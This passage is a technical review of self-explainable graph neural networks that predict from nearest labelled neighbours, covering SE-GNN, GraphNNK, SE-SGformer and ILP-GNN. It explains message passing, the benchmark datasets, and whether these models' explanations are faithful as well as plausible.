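# Graph neural networks that classify by nearest neighbours or learned prototypes, and whether their explanations are faithful

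## Background: graph networks, explanation by example, and faithfulness

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input, which is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and companies use them to detect fraud and recommend products. Like most neural networks, GNNs return a prediction without a reason that a person could check. One remedy is to change the last step of the network so that it compares the input with labelled examples or with prototypes (learned typical patterns of each class), and gives it the label of the most similar ones. The designers of such models argue that this comparison is a faithful explanation because it produces the prediction. Whether they are right depends partly on how a GNN turns a graph into numbers.

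### Graphs, message passing and embeddings

Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In a citation graph, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the features give each atom's chemical element.

GNNs mostly perform node classification or graph classification. In node classification, there is typically one large graph with labels on some of its nodes, and the network predicts the missing labels, such as the topic of each paper in a citation graph. In graph classification, each example is a separate graph and the label applies to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

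For both tasks the network works by message passing, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break into three steps. Each node receives a message from every neighbour, combines the messages into one, and uses the result to update its own vector. For node *i* at layer *l*, leaving out any information on the type of edge, this gives

$$h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(h_i^{l-1},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}) : j \text{ a neighbour of } i\}\big).$$

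Suppose paper A has the features (4, 0), meaning that it contains the word "protein" four times and "network" never. It has edges to B, with features (0, 2), and to C, with features (2, 4). A very simple GNN averages the neighbours' vectors, which gives (1, 3), and then averages the result with A's own vector, which gives (2.5, 1.5). All the other nodes update in the same way simultaneously. Suppose also that C has one other neighbour, D, with features (0, 8), and that B's only neighbour is A. After the first round B holds (2, 1) and C holds (2, 4), so the second round changes A's vector to (2.25, 2.0). If D had been (0, 0), A would have ended at (2.25, 1.5), so D affects A's vector even though no edge joins them. A real GNN also multiplies by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function at each round, so the numbers are soon no longer word counts.

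A node's embedding is its vector after the last round. For graph classification, the network pools the node embeddings into one embedding for the whole graph, often by averaging or adding them.

An ordinary classifier then applies a final layer of weights. For each class, it multiplies the numbers in the embedding by that class's weights and adds them up. The softmax function turns these scores $z$ into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. With weights (1, −1) for biology and (−0.5, 1) for computer science, paper A scores 0.25 and 0.875, so the classifier predicts computer science with a probability of about 65%. This arithmetic is easy to follow, but it explains very little once the embedding has 64 or 128 coordinates. Each coordinate mixes the features of a whole neighbourhood, so a chemist can't use the fact that coordinate 37 has a large weight.

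### Explainers that stand outside the model

The first widely used approach was the post-hoc explainer, a separate method that explains a network after training without changing it. For each prediction, GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph and a few node features on which the trained network still gives the same answer. A year later, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. It trains a second neural network that takes the trained network's embeddings as input and gives every edge a weight, so it can explain new graphs without a new search.

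The trouble with any outside explainer is that it can be wrong about the model. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the general case briefly: an explanation that approximates a model must fail somewhere, since a perfect approximation could simply replace the model. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. On their account, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond what age and criminal history would account for. (How COMPAS does depend on race remains unclear, they add.)

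This objection applies less to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer than to a stand-in model, because they run the actual network on the reduced graph. Their weak point is the search for that graph. A graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs, too many to try, so both methods let an edge be partly present, with a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent. Ying and colleagues concede that the convexity assumption behind their objective does not hold for neural networks, though they report that the search often finds good explanations anyway. A graph with partly present edges is also unlike anything in the network's training data. The resulting subgraph may therefore reflect the search as well as the network.

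Self-interpretable models, which many papers call "self-explainable", produce their explanation as part of making the prediction. In *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, Dai and Wang (2021) say they built one because post-hoc explainers may misrepresent the model they explain. Rudin and colleagues go further and want such models to replace black boxes with post-hoc explanations wherever the stakes are high. They are advocating for this approach as well as surveying it, since Rudin and Chen also designed the best-known prototype network for images.

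### Explanation by example

Rudin and colleagues use house pricing to illustrate what form a built-in explanation should take. An estate agent who says that the price comes from the roof and the backyard has identified the relevant parts without explaining how they determine the price. An agent who also shows the sale prices of comparable houses, and how their roofs and backyards compare, has explained how the price was calculated. Explanation by example aims to give this second kind of answer, and it has two main forms.

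The older form is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which dates back to the 1950s. It stores the training examples, finds the *k* closest to a new input, and predicts their most common label. Distance between raw inputs is often a poor guide to similarity (two photographs of the same digit can differ in nearly every pixel), so later versions measure distance between embeddings.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied nearest neighbours to every layer of an image classifier. They trained a network normally and stored each layer's output for each training image. For a new image, they found the 75 training images with the most similar outputs at each layer. For each candidate label, they counted the neighbours with a different label and compared that count with the counts for a held-out set of labelled images. They predicted the label whose count was least unusual.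 Accuracy was almost the same as the plain network's: 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. The neighbours' labels determine the prediction, so they are real evidence of how it was made. But four layers would give 300 neighbours, more than anyone would inspect to understand one prediction. The embeddings also come from a network trained for a softmax layer, and that training doesn't encourage neighbours to be similar in ways people would recognise. SE-GNN, the graph model of Dai and Wang, uses only a few labelled nodes per prediction and trains its embeddings for the comparison itself.

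The other form of explanation by example uses prototypes. A prototype model compares the input with a small set of typical cases, because searching the whole training set is slow and the nearest example may be unusual for its class. Most later work copies ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues presented in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species.

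ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. A prototype $p_j$ is a learned vector of the same length. The network computes the distance from the prototype to each of the 49 patch vectors $z$ and keeps the best match:

$$g_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that bird's head and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. For each class, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the similarities, with one weight per prototype, and the model predicts the class with the largest sum.

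A learned prototype is a vector and cannot be displayed as an image, so Chen and colleagues added a step called projection. During training, they replace each prototype with the embedding of the closest patch from any training image of the same class. The model can then display that patch next to the part of a new bird that resembles it. Chen and colleagues argue that these comparisons, unlike post-hoc explanations, are used in the classification.

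That claim is right about the similarity scores but less secure for the pictures. ProtoPNet shows where a match occurred by stretching the 7 by 7 grid of scores over the photograph as a heat map, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But a patch vector from a deep convolutional network can depend on pixels well outside its square, just as paper A's embedding depended on D.

A model can also be explained with prototypes even if it does not work by comparison. Ying and colleagues align GNNExplainer's subgraphs for many nodes of one class and merge them into a class prototype, although the network they explain contains no prototypes. In *DGPExplainer*, Hu, Fan and Li (2026) extract prototypes from trained networks for graphs that change over time, and warn that prototypes obtained this way may be artefacts of the extraction method.

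### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what actually produced the prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which it matches what people expect, or what the designers of a dataset planted there. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a network might label a molecule as mutagenic, with an explanation that highlights its nitro group (one nitrogen atom with two oxygens). A chemist would find this plausible, because nitro groups on carbon rings are a known cause of mutations. But the explanation would be unfaithful if the network had actually relied on the molecule's size, because the mutagenic molecules in its training data happened to be larger.

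Testing whether the explanation is sufficient and necessary would expose it. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the input changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the part of the input it highlights changes. In the imagined case, trimming the molecule down to little more than its nitro group would change the prediction, so the group is not sufficient. Swapping the group for another of the same size would not change the prediction, so the group is not necessary.

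An explanation that passes the sufficiency test may fail the necessity test, and vice versa. If a molecule has two nitro groups and a network responds to either, each group is sufficient for the prediction but neither is necessary on its own. The complete input is always sufficient, so an explanation's size also matters. GNNExplainer's objective rewards sufficiency because it measures how well the subgraph alone preserves the prediction. Ying and colleagues also consider necessity, describing a node whose removal sharply lowers the predicted probability as a good counterfactual explanation.

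Models that classify by comparison have an advantage in faithfulness because they use their similarity scores to make the prediction. But readers see a drawing of a case, often with one part highlighted, rather than the similarity between two vectors, and they have to infer what the two cases have in common. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) give the example of two red, round objects, where a person might suppose that colour made them similar when the model used shape. ProtoPNet's prototypes had the same problem early on, and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method to explain them.

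Graphs make the problem harder because message passing spreads information beyond the part of the graph shown in a drawing. A picture of papers A, B and C would omit D, even though D affected A's embedding. ProtGNN, a graph classifier modelled on ProtoPNet, shows a subgraph next to each prototype, and that subgraph can also leave out nodes that affected the embedding. So a model may predict by comparing cases, yet its explanation may misrepresent the comparison.

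### The recurring datasets

Eight datasets recur in tests of these models. Three are synthetic and start from Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs, random graphs that grow one node at a time, where each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges. The datasets' designers then attach small fixed shapes, called motifs, which determine the labels.

| Dataset | Task | Contents |
|---|---|---|
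| Cora | node | about 2,700 machine-learning papers joined by citations, in seven topics |
| Citeseer | node | about 3,300 computer-science papers joined by citations, in six topics |
| Pubmed | node | about 19,700 papers on diabetes joined by citations, in three classes |
| BA-Shapes | node | one BA graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached; the label is top, middle or bottom of a house, or none of these |
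| MUTAG | graph | molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium |
| BBBP | graph | about 2,000 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier |
| Ba2Motif | graph | BA graphs with either a house or a five-node cycle attached; the motif is the label |
| BAMultiShapes | graph | 1,000 BA graphs with houses, grids and wheels; one class has exactly two of the three motifs, the other has none, one or all three |

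Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use the name MUTAG for a set of 4,337 molecules, but elsewhere it often means an older set of 188. Luo and colleagues introduced Ba2Motif under the name BA-2motifs. They give its size as 800 graphs in their text but 1,000 in their table of statistics.

Planted motifs make explanations easy to score. Both teams count edges inside the motif as correct and edges outside it as wrong, then measure how well an explainer's weights separate the two. This measures plausibility, and on MUTAG the result depends on who decides which edges are correct. Ying and colleagues credit GNNExplainer with correctly finding the carbon ring together with the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. A year later, Luo and colleagues treated the ring as an error because rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules. Neither judgement is based on what the trained network used. Even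 on Ba2Motif, where the motif determines the label, a network could classify every graph correctly by detecting houses and assigning everything else to the cycle class. An explanation that highlighted the cycle would then get a perfect score even though the network had never learned to detect cycles.

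## Predicting from the nearest labelled neighbours

SE-GNN, Dai and Wang's node classifier, finds the K labelled nodes most similar to each unlabelled node and takes a weighted vote of their labels. It explains why it put a Cora paper under neural networks by listing similar labelled papers, each with a similarity score and pairs of matching citations from around that paper and the one being classified.

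SE-GNN computes one similarity for the nodes and another for their surroundings, then adds them. Papernot and McDaniel had found neighbours using an image classifier's embeddings. Dai and Wang decided against doing much the same with an ordinary trained GNN because its embeddings mix a node's own features with the structure around it, so a reader couldn't tell which of the two made a similarity high.

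### Comparing nodes and their surroundings

The encoder starts with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that processes each node's features without using any edges. One graph-convolution layer, a common form of message passing, then adds information from the node's direct neighbours:

$$H^m=\mathrm{MLP}(X),\qquad H=\sigma(\tilde A H^m W)+H^m,\qquad \tilde A=D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}$$

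Here X contains the node features, A shows which nodes share an edge, D contains each node's number of edges, W contains learned weights and σ is a nonlinear function. Multiplying by Ã blends each node with its neighbours and corrects for how many edges they have. Adding H^m again at the end is a residual connection that preserves the node's own encoded features alongside what came from its neighbours. In the experiments the MLP has two layers and each embedding has 64 coordinates.

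Dai and Wang stop at one round of message passing because repeated rounds tend to make all embeddings alike, a problem called over-smoothing. In the earlier example, one round of averaging reduced the distance between the vectors of papers A and B from about 4.5 to 0.7. After many rounds, most nodes would be close to most others, so a node's nearest neighbours would be little help in predicting its label.

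The node similarity between a target node *t* and a labelled node *l* is $s^n(t,l)=\mathrm{sim}(h_t,h_l)$. The function sim can be cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It can also depend on distance. Dai and Wang allow both and don't state which one they used, though the choice affects the vote.

For the surroundings, SE-GNN gives every edge an embedding, the average of the embeddings of its two end nodes. It collects the M edges within two steps of the target and the edges within two steps of the labelled node. Each edge *e* near the target then gets a partner, the most similar edge *e′* near the labelled node, and the structure similarity is the average over these pairs:

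$$s^e(t,l)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e\ \text{near}\ t}\ \max_{e'\ \text{near}\ l}\ \mathrm{sim}(e,e')$$

If the target has three nearby edges and their best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the structure similarity is the average, 0.7. SE-GNN can display the three pairs, so a reader can see that the third edge had no good match.

The pairing runs only from the target's edges to the labelled node's, so several edges near the target can share a partner, and unmatched edges near the labelled node don't count. A target with a single citation can therefore match a labelled paper with fifty citations perfectly, while the reverse comparison could score badly. The pairs also don't record how the edges connect to each other. Three edges that form a triangle can match three edges in a row, provided the end nodes have similar embeddings. "Structure similarity" is therefore closer to comparing two collections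 of edges than two shapes. Because the encoder has already combined each node with its direct neighbours, nodes three steps from the target also influence the score, although the drawing ends at two.

Dai and Wang attacked the Citeseer graph by altering up to 25% of its edges. At the 25% rate, SE-GNN was over 10% more accurate than a standard graph convolutional network (GCN). They suggest that false edges get low similarities and so drop out of the comparison. Because the pairing is one-way, this works for false edges near the labelled node, which can go unmatched, but every edge near the target counts in the average. A false edge near the target therefore lowers the score, though perhaps by a similar amount for every labelled node.

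The overall similarity is a weighted sum, $s=\lambda s^n+(1-\lambda)s^e$. Dai and Wang set λ to 0.5 for all their datasets, so nodes and surroundings count equally.

### The vote

SE-GNN ranks all the labelled nodes by overall similarity and keeps the top K. A softmax turns their similarities into weights, and the probability of each class is the total weight of the neighbours with that label:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}},\qquad \hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i\,y_i$$

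The temperature τ controls how far the closest neighbours outweigh the rest. With K = 3 and λ = 0.5, a prediction might look like this:

| Neighbour | Class | Node similarity | Structure similarity | Overall | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Q | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| R | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

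Class 1 is predicted at both temperatures, with a probability of 70% at one and 91% at the other. In other cases, the prediction depends on the temperature. If one neighbour of class 1 has a similarity of 0.9 and two neighbours of class 2 each have a similarity of 0.5, the prediction is class 2 with a probability of 57% at a temperature of 1, but class 1 with a probability of 96% at 0.1.

Dai and Wang fix the temperature at 1. If they used cosine similarity, the vote is close to an unweighted count, since a neighbour at 0.9 has only about 1.35 times the weight of one at 0.6. Similarity would then determine which neighbours are included but hardly affect how much each one counts. A distance-based similarity can vary over a wider range, so the weights could differ more.

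They also use many neighbours, choosing K from 25, 40 and 50. They say they use the standard splits of Cora and Pubmed but don't give the number of labels. The split usually called standard has 20 labelled nodes per class. If they used it, even a perfect ranking on Cora must include at least five neighbours of the wrong class when K is 25, and at least 30 when K is 50. The right class can still win, since the wrong votes may be spread over the other six classes. Pubmed has only three classes, so 50 neighbours would be all but ten of its 60 labelled nodes, and the result would depend largely on which ten were left out.

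They may not have run exactly this, because their training procedure draws more than K labelled nodes from the target's own class, and a class with 20 labelled nodes can't supply that many when K is at least 25. They may have used more labels, used a smaller K during training, or drawn the same nodes repeatedly.

For any K, the neighbours' labels and weights fully determine the prediction, so a reader can recompute it. The reader can also check each overall similarity, because it splits into a node part and a structure part, and the structure part splits into edge pairs. Beyond that, the reader has only embeddings and must guess why two of them are close.

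SE-GNN can also highlight a subgraph around the target, but this subgraph is less closely connected to the prediction. SE-GNN scores each edge by its average similarity to its counterparts around all K neighbours, then removes edges below a threshold. This assumes that an important edge should have a counterpart near every neighbour. But the average gives equal weight to all neighbours, including those whose labels differ from the predicted class. A kind of edge that occurs throughout the graph will score highly even if it doesn't help separate the classes.

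### Training the similarity

A natural way to train such a model is to leave out one labelled node at a time, let the other labelled nodes vote on it, and adjust the network whenever the vote is wrong. Dai and Wang rejected this leave-one-out method for two reasons. Only the K nearest neighbours would take part, and these are already fairly similar to the target, so the network would learn little about separating clearly different nodes. Each training step would also require a search through all the labelled nodes, which is slow when there are many.

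Instead, for each labelled node they draw 20 random nodes with other labels, called negatives. They also draw a random set of nodes with the same label and keep the K most similar as positives. The loss for the node is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{\text{positives}}e^{s/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{positives}}e^{s/\tau}+\sum_{\text{negatives}}e^{s/\tau}}$$

Suppose two positives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, and two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the fraction is 0.58 and the loss is 0.54. If training lowers the first negative's similarity from 0.6 to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44. The network learns to put nodes of the same class near each other and away from the rest. It is never trained on the vote used for prediction, in which the K nearest neighbours are chosen from nodes of every class.

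Labels only indicate whether two nodes should be similar overall. They don't indicate which edges should match, and they leave out the unlabelled nodes, which are the ones that need explanations. Dai and Wang therefore add two contrastive losses, which train the network to recognise the same item in two altered versions of the graph. They make the versions by masking node features at a rate of 20% and replacing 10% of the edges with false ones. For a node *i*, the loss compares its embedding in one version with its own embedding in the other, $\tilde h_+$, and with those of 100 different nodes:

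$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\tilde h_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\tilde h_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum includes the matching node as well as the others. A second loss of the same form applies to edges. The full objective is $L_c+\alpha L_n+\beta L_e$, where $L_c$ is the label loss, $L_n$ is the node loss, $L_e$ is the edge loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights.

On Pubmed, values of α and β between 0.001 and 0.01 generally worked well. A larger α let the node loss dominate and made both the predictions and the neighbours worse. Dai and Wang also report large drops in performance when they removed either contrastive loss, or when they compared surroundings of one step instead of two. On their measures, then, the extra training helps the model find better matches. The training is still indirect, because recognising an edge after some damage is easier than finding its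 counterpart around another node.

### Testing the neighbours and the matches

Dai and Wang compare SE-GNN with three simpler models, which find the nearest labelled nodes using the final embeddings of an ordinary trained network. The three networks are an MLP, a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours in the graph.

The simplest test counts how many of a node's nearest labelled neighbours have its true label. SE-GNN did best on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed for lists of one to eight neighbours. This is weak evidence about the explanation, because a neighbour with the right label is useful for prediction but may be a poor comparison.

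For a more direct judgement, 30 annotators each rated at least 15 explanations from the same three datasets. They saw drawings of the target's surroundings and those of its neighbours, with nodes positioned by their features. SE-GNN's average ratings were 0.763 on Cora, 0.733 on Citeseer and 0.674 on Pubmed. The neighbours from a GCN got 0.405, 0.311 and 0.348, and those from an MLP never exceeded 0.09. However, Dai and Wang describe a rating of 0 as "similar" and 1 as "dissimilar", which would make SE-GNN the worst of the four methods. They conclude the opposite, so they probably reversed the scale in their description.

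The third test uses Syn-Cora, a dataset Dai and Wang built in which the correct matches are known. They cut 21 small neighbourhoods out of Cora, three per class, made altered copies of each, and attached the copies to another part of the Cora graph. A copy's true neighbours are the other copies of the same original, and each edge has a known counterpart. SE-GNN matched 81.1% of the edges correctly, compared with 25.1% for the GCN's embeddings and 18.2% for the GIN's.

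This gap partly reflects how each model was trained. The copies differ from their originals by noise in the features and edges, which is close to what SE-GNN's contrastive training simulates. The GCN and GIN were never trained to match edges and don't use edge matching to predict. They still classified 94.8% and 94.6% of the nodes correctly, against 97.7% for SE-GNN, so a network can label most Syn-Cora nodes correctly while getting most of the matches wrong.

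The same applies to SE-GNN itself. Its released code, *A PyTorch implementation of "Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network"* (Dai and Wang, 2021), lists four reference runs on a version of Syn-Cora generated with different random seeds. Accuracy was 100% in every run, but 14.6% to 20.1% of the edge matches were wrong. The wrong matches entered the similarity scores without changing any label, so a good score for matching can't show that the predictions depended on correct matches.

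BA-Shapes tests the highlighted subgraph, scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge inside a planted house ranks above one outside it. SE-GNN scored 98.1%, PGExplainer 98.7% and GNNExplainer 95.6%. The first two differ by less than the variation between runs. The dataset suits SE-GNN's method well. The houses all have the same shape, so an edge in one house has close counterparts in the others, while edges in the random base graph vary. BA-Shapes also has no node features, so Dai and Wang supplied each node's number of edges and triangles. In an isolated house these are (2, 1) for the top, (3, 1) for the middle nodes and (2, 0) for the bottom ones, so the features already come close to giving the answer.

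All these tests measure plausibility, and none changes the input to see whether the prediction also changes. This matters little for the vote, because the neighbours determine the result by construction, but the edge matches and the highlighted subgraph aren't guaranteed to determine it. With K at 25 or more, readers are also unlikely to see every neighbour that voted.

### Fewer neighbours for whole graphs

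A nearest-neighbour module for graph classification can shorten the list by removing redundant neighbours. Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, train a GIN with an ordinary softmax layer and then replace that layer with a vote among training graphs. They retrieve the 50 nearest graphs, but instead of weighting each by its own similarity, they look for the combination that best reconstructs the new graph's embedding. The method, non-negative kernel regression, finds the weights θ that minimise

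$$1-2\,\theta^{\top}k+\theta^{\top}K\theta,\qquad \theta\ge 0$$

where *k* contains the similarities between the new graph and its neighbours and the matrix *K* contains the similarities among the neighbours. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, then count the labels.

Suppose two neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new graph. If their similarity to each other is 0.95, the best solution gives the second a weight of zero, because it adds nothing beyond the first. If it is only 0.5, both stay, with about 59% and 41% of the weight. Both would count almost equally in SE-GNN's vote in either case. Removing near-duplicates makes an explanation easier to read, and the remaining neighbours still produce the prediction exactly.

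Bolević and colleagues tested this only on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds. With the network's best validation checkpoint, accuracy at epoch 90 was 82.7% with the vote and 77.9% with softmax. With the final training snapshot, the vote generally did worse than softmax, so its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the embeddings. They don't report how many of the 50 graphs typically keep a weight, and they didn't test the explanations. The network's only information about an atom was its number of bonds. Two molecules could therefore be close neighbours while containing different elements, and a chemist shown the pair might look for a chemical resemblance that played no part in the prediction.

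### Predicting trust and distrust

*Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the edges of a signed graph, where each edge is positive or negative. In the Bitcoin-Alpha and Bitcoin-OTC datasets, for example, edges record whether users of a trading site trust or distrust each other. The paper's model, SE-SGformer, predicts the sign of an edge that is known to exist. It does so by comparing distances instead of using the usual neural decoder, a network that turns two node embeddings into a sign.

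The encoder is a transformer, a network in which every node can draw on every other. For each pair of nodes it computes an attention score that determines how much node *i* takes from node *j*:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{(h_iW_Q)(h_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+\hat A_{ij}+b_{ij}$$

The first term compares the two nodes' current vectors through learned weights. The graphs have no node features, so these vectors start from coordinates computed from the graph's structure, plus learned vectors for how many positive and negative edges the node has. The second term records whether the two nodes share an edge and, if so, its sign.

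The third term comes from random walks. The encoder multiplies the length of a walk between two nodes by the signs of its edges. A walk over one trust edge and one distrust edge gives −2, while a walk over two distrust edges gives +2, so the enemy of an enemy counts as a friend. The term uses the inverse of this number, which gives short walks more influence. When Li and colleagues used shortest paths instead of random walks, accuracy on Bitcoin-Alpha fell from 89.9% to 86.2%.

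To predict whether user *i* trusts user *j*, SE-SGformer selects the K trusted neighbours whose embeddings are nearest to *i* and the K distrusted neighbours whose embeddings are farthest away. It computes the median distance in each group, $d_{ip}$ for trusted and $d_{in}$ for distrusted neighbours. It predicts trust if the distance $d_{ij}$ between *i* and *j* is closer to $d_{ip}$, and distrust if it is closer to $d_{in}$. For example, if the trusted neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and the distrusted ones at 3.0, 3.4 and 4.0, the medians are 1.2 and 3.4. If *j* is at distance 2.0, the model predicts trust because 2.0 is closer to 1.2.

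In this example the model predicts trust for any distance below 2.3, the midpoint of the two medians. The neighbours of user *i* only set this threshold. The equations use only distances from *i*, although Li and colleagues describe the decision as resting on how similar *j* is to those neighbours. User *j* could be as far from *i* as the trusted neighbours are, but on the opposite side and very unlike them. Li and colleagues set K to 40, but since only the median counts, the model could swap most of the 40 neighbours for others on the same side of it without changing a prediction. The neighbours therefore explain a prediction much less well than they do in SE-GNN, where each one contributes its own share of the vote.

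An explanation from SE-SGformer could present someone as distrusted by a user who never rated them. Over 80% of the nodes in Bitcoin-Alpha have no negative edges, so SE-SGformer infers likely negative relations to fill the list of distrusted neighbours. It does this with a random walker that changes sign at each negative edge and sometimes returns to its starting point.

Training also still uses the neural decoder, a learned classifier that predicts the sign from the two embeddings. The loss includes this classifier and terms that pull trusted pairs closer than unconnected ones and push distrusted pairs farther apart. The final prediction doesn't use the classifier, but it depends on distances between embeddings that the classifier helped train.

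Li and colleagues measure explanation quality as the share of selected neighbours that appear in a reference list. SE-SGformer scores 75.2% on Bitcoin-OTC, 94.5% on Bitcoin-Alpha and 76.1% on a set of Amazon music ratings, while none of the four other signed-graph models exceeds 62%. For each node, the reference list consists of the nodes in the whole graph whose embeddings are nearest to and farthest from its own. A nearby node counts as a correct positive neighbour whether or not the user trusts it. The score therefore mainly measures how well selection among a node's neighbours agrees with selection among all nodes, and provides little information about either plausibility or faithfulness.

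Li and colleagues leave out a baseline that their accuracy figures need, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common sign. The second column of the table below estimates it as the share of edges with that sign, calculated from their counts for each dataset. The estimate holds if the test edges have the same balance of signs. The best rival is either SGCN, a graph convolutional network adapted to signed edges, or SGCL, which adds contrastive training.

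| Dataset | Commoner sign (%) | SE-SGformer (%) | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-music | 80.3 | 79.2 | 78.3 (SGCL) |
| Epinions | 72.8 | 72.8 | 87.0 (SGCN) |
| KuaiRand | 55.7 | 56.9 | 62.9 (SGCN) |
| KuaiRec | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.1 (SGCN) |
| WikiRfa | 78.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 (SGCN) |
| WikiElec | 78.5 | 80.6 | 79.6 (SGCL) |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 90.0 | 90.0 | 88.2 (SGCN) |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 93.6 | 89.9 | 88.0 (SGCN) |

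SE-SGformer beats all its rivals on six of the eight datasets, but it never beats always giving the same answer by more than about two points, and on Bitcoin-Alpha it falls almost four points short of that baseline. On Epinions, SGCN's result shows that a model can learn much more about the signs than SE-SGformer did. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often SE-SGformer identifies distrust. If it rarely does, its explanations for distrust are of little use, however it produces them.

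### Neighbours as part of a learned score

A model can also show the reader the neighbours it selects without basing its prediction on them alone. *Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents ILP-GNN, which predicts whether two nodes should have an edge, such as whether two researchers are likely to collaborate. It explains a predicted link between *i* and *j* by showing K neighbours of *i* that resemble *j*, and K neighbours of *j* that resemble *i*. If a researcher already works with several people like *j*, a link to *j* is plausible.

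Like SE-GNN, ILP-GNN scores each neighbour by a weighted sum of two similarities, embedding similarity (weight 0.7) and closeness in the graph (weight 0.3). It measures closeness with personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps returning to its starting node. It first selects neighbours that *i* and *j* share, then fills the remaining places with the highest scorers. Zhu and colleagues try values of K from 1 to 6 and find that 2 to 4 generally works well, so a reader could inspect the whole selection.

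The model then blends the selected neighbours into the embedding of each node and multiplies the results:

$$h_i=h_i^r+\beta\sum_{c}b_{ic}h_c^r,\qquad p_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}(h_i^{\top}h_j)$$

The vector $h_i^r$ is the node's embedding before the blending, the weights $b_{ic}$ come from a softmax over the neighbours' scores, and the sigmoid function turns the product into a probability. The first term of the expanded product, $h_i^r\cdot h_j^r$, doesn't depend on which neighbours are selected. Suppose the initial embeddings of *i* and *j* are (2, 0) and (1, 1), β is 0.5, and each node has one selected neighbour, with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0) respectively. The predicted probability is 98.6%. Without the selected neighbours it would be 88.1%, so the model would have predicted the link anyway. The initial embeddings have also been through a round of message passing, so they already contain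 information from all the neighbours, including those the explanation leaves out.

Zhu and colleagues use the training loss to make predictions depend on the selected neighbours. For each true link, they replace the selected neighbours with other neighbours chosen at random and penalise the model unless the link's predicted probability drops by at least 0.5. Since no probability exceeds 1, the model avoids the penalty only if it gives the link a probability of 0.5 or less with the random neighbours. For pairs without a link, a second penalty keeps the neighbours' similarity scores low. This training encourages the model to rely on the neighbours it shows, but can't guarantee that it does so for any particular prediction, because each penalty is only one part of the loss.

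They also test whether the model's predictions depend on its highest-scoring neighbours, which Dai and Wang didn't do for SE-GNN. They delete the top one to four neighbours and measure how much worse the model predicts links. Performance fell further for ILP-GNN than for two other models that weight neighbours, so its top neighbours had more influence on its predictions. This tests necessity, but only on average over many links, so an individual prediction could still resemble the example above.

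Their other test uses synthetic graphs in which a few known neighbours account for each link. In the medium-density graph, ILP-GNN's top choice was one of these neighbours 81.3% of the time, against 28.4% for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GNNExplainer scored 27.2% and random choice 26.4%. The test favours ILP-GNN, because Zhu and colleagues generated the links from node similarity and closeness in the graph, which are also ILP-GNN's criteria for choosing neighbours. As on Syn-Cora, finding the planted explanation made very little difference to the predictions, with AUCs of 83.4% for ILP-GNN and 83.0% for the GAT.

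## Classifying a graph by its similarity to learned prototypes

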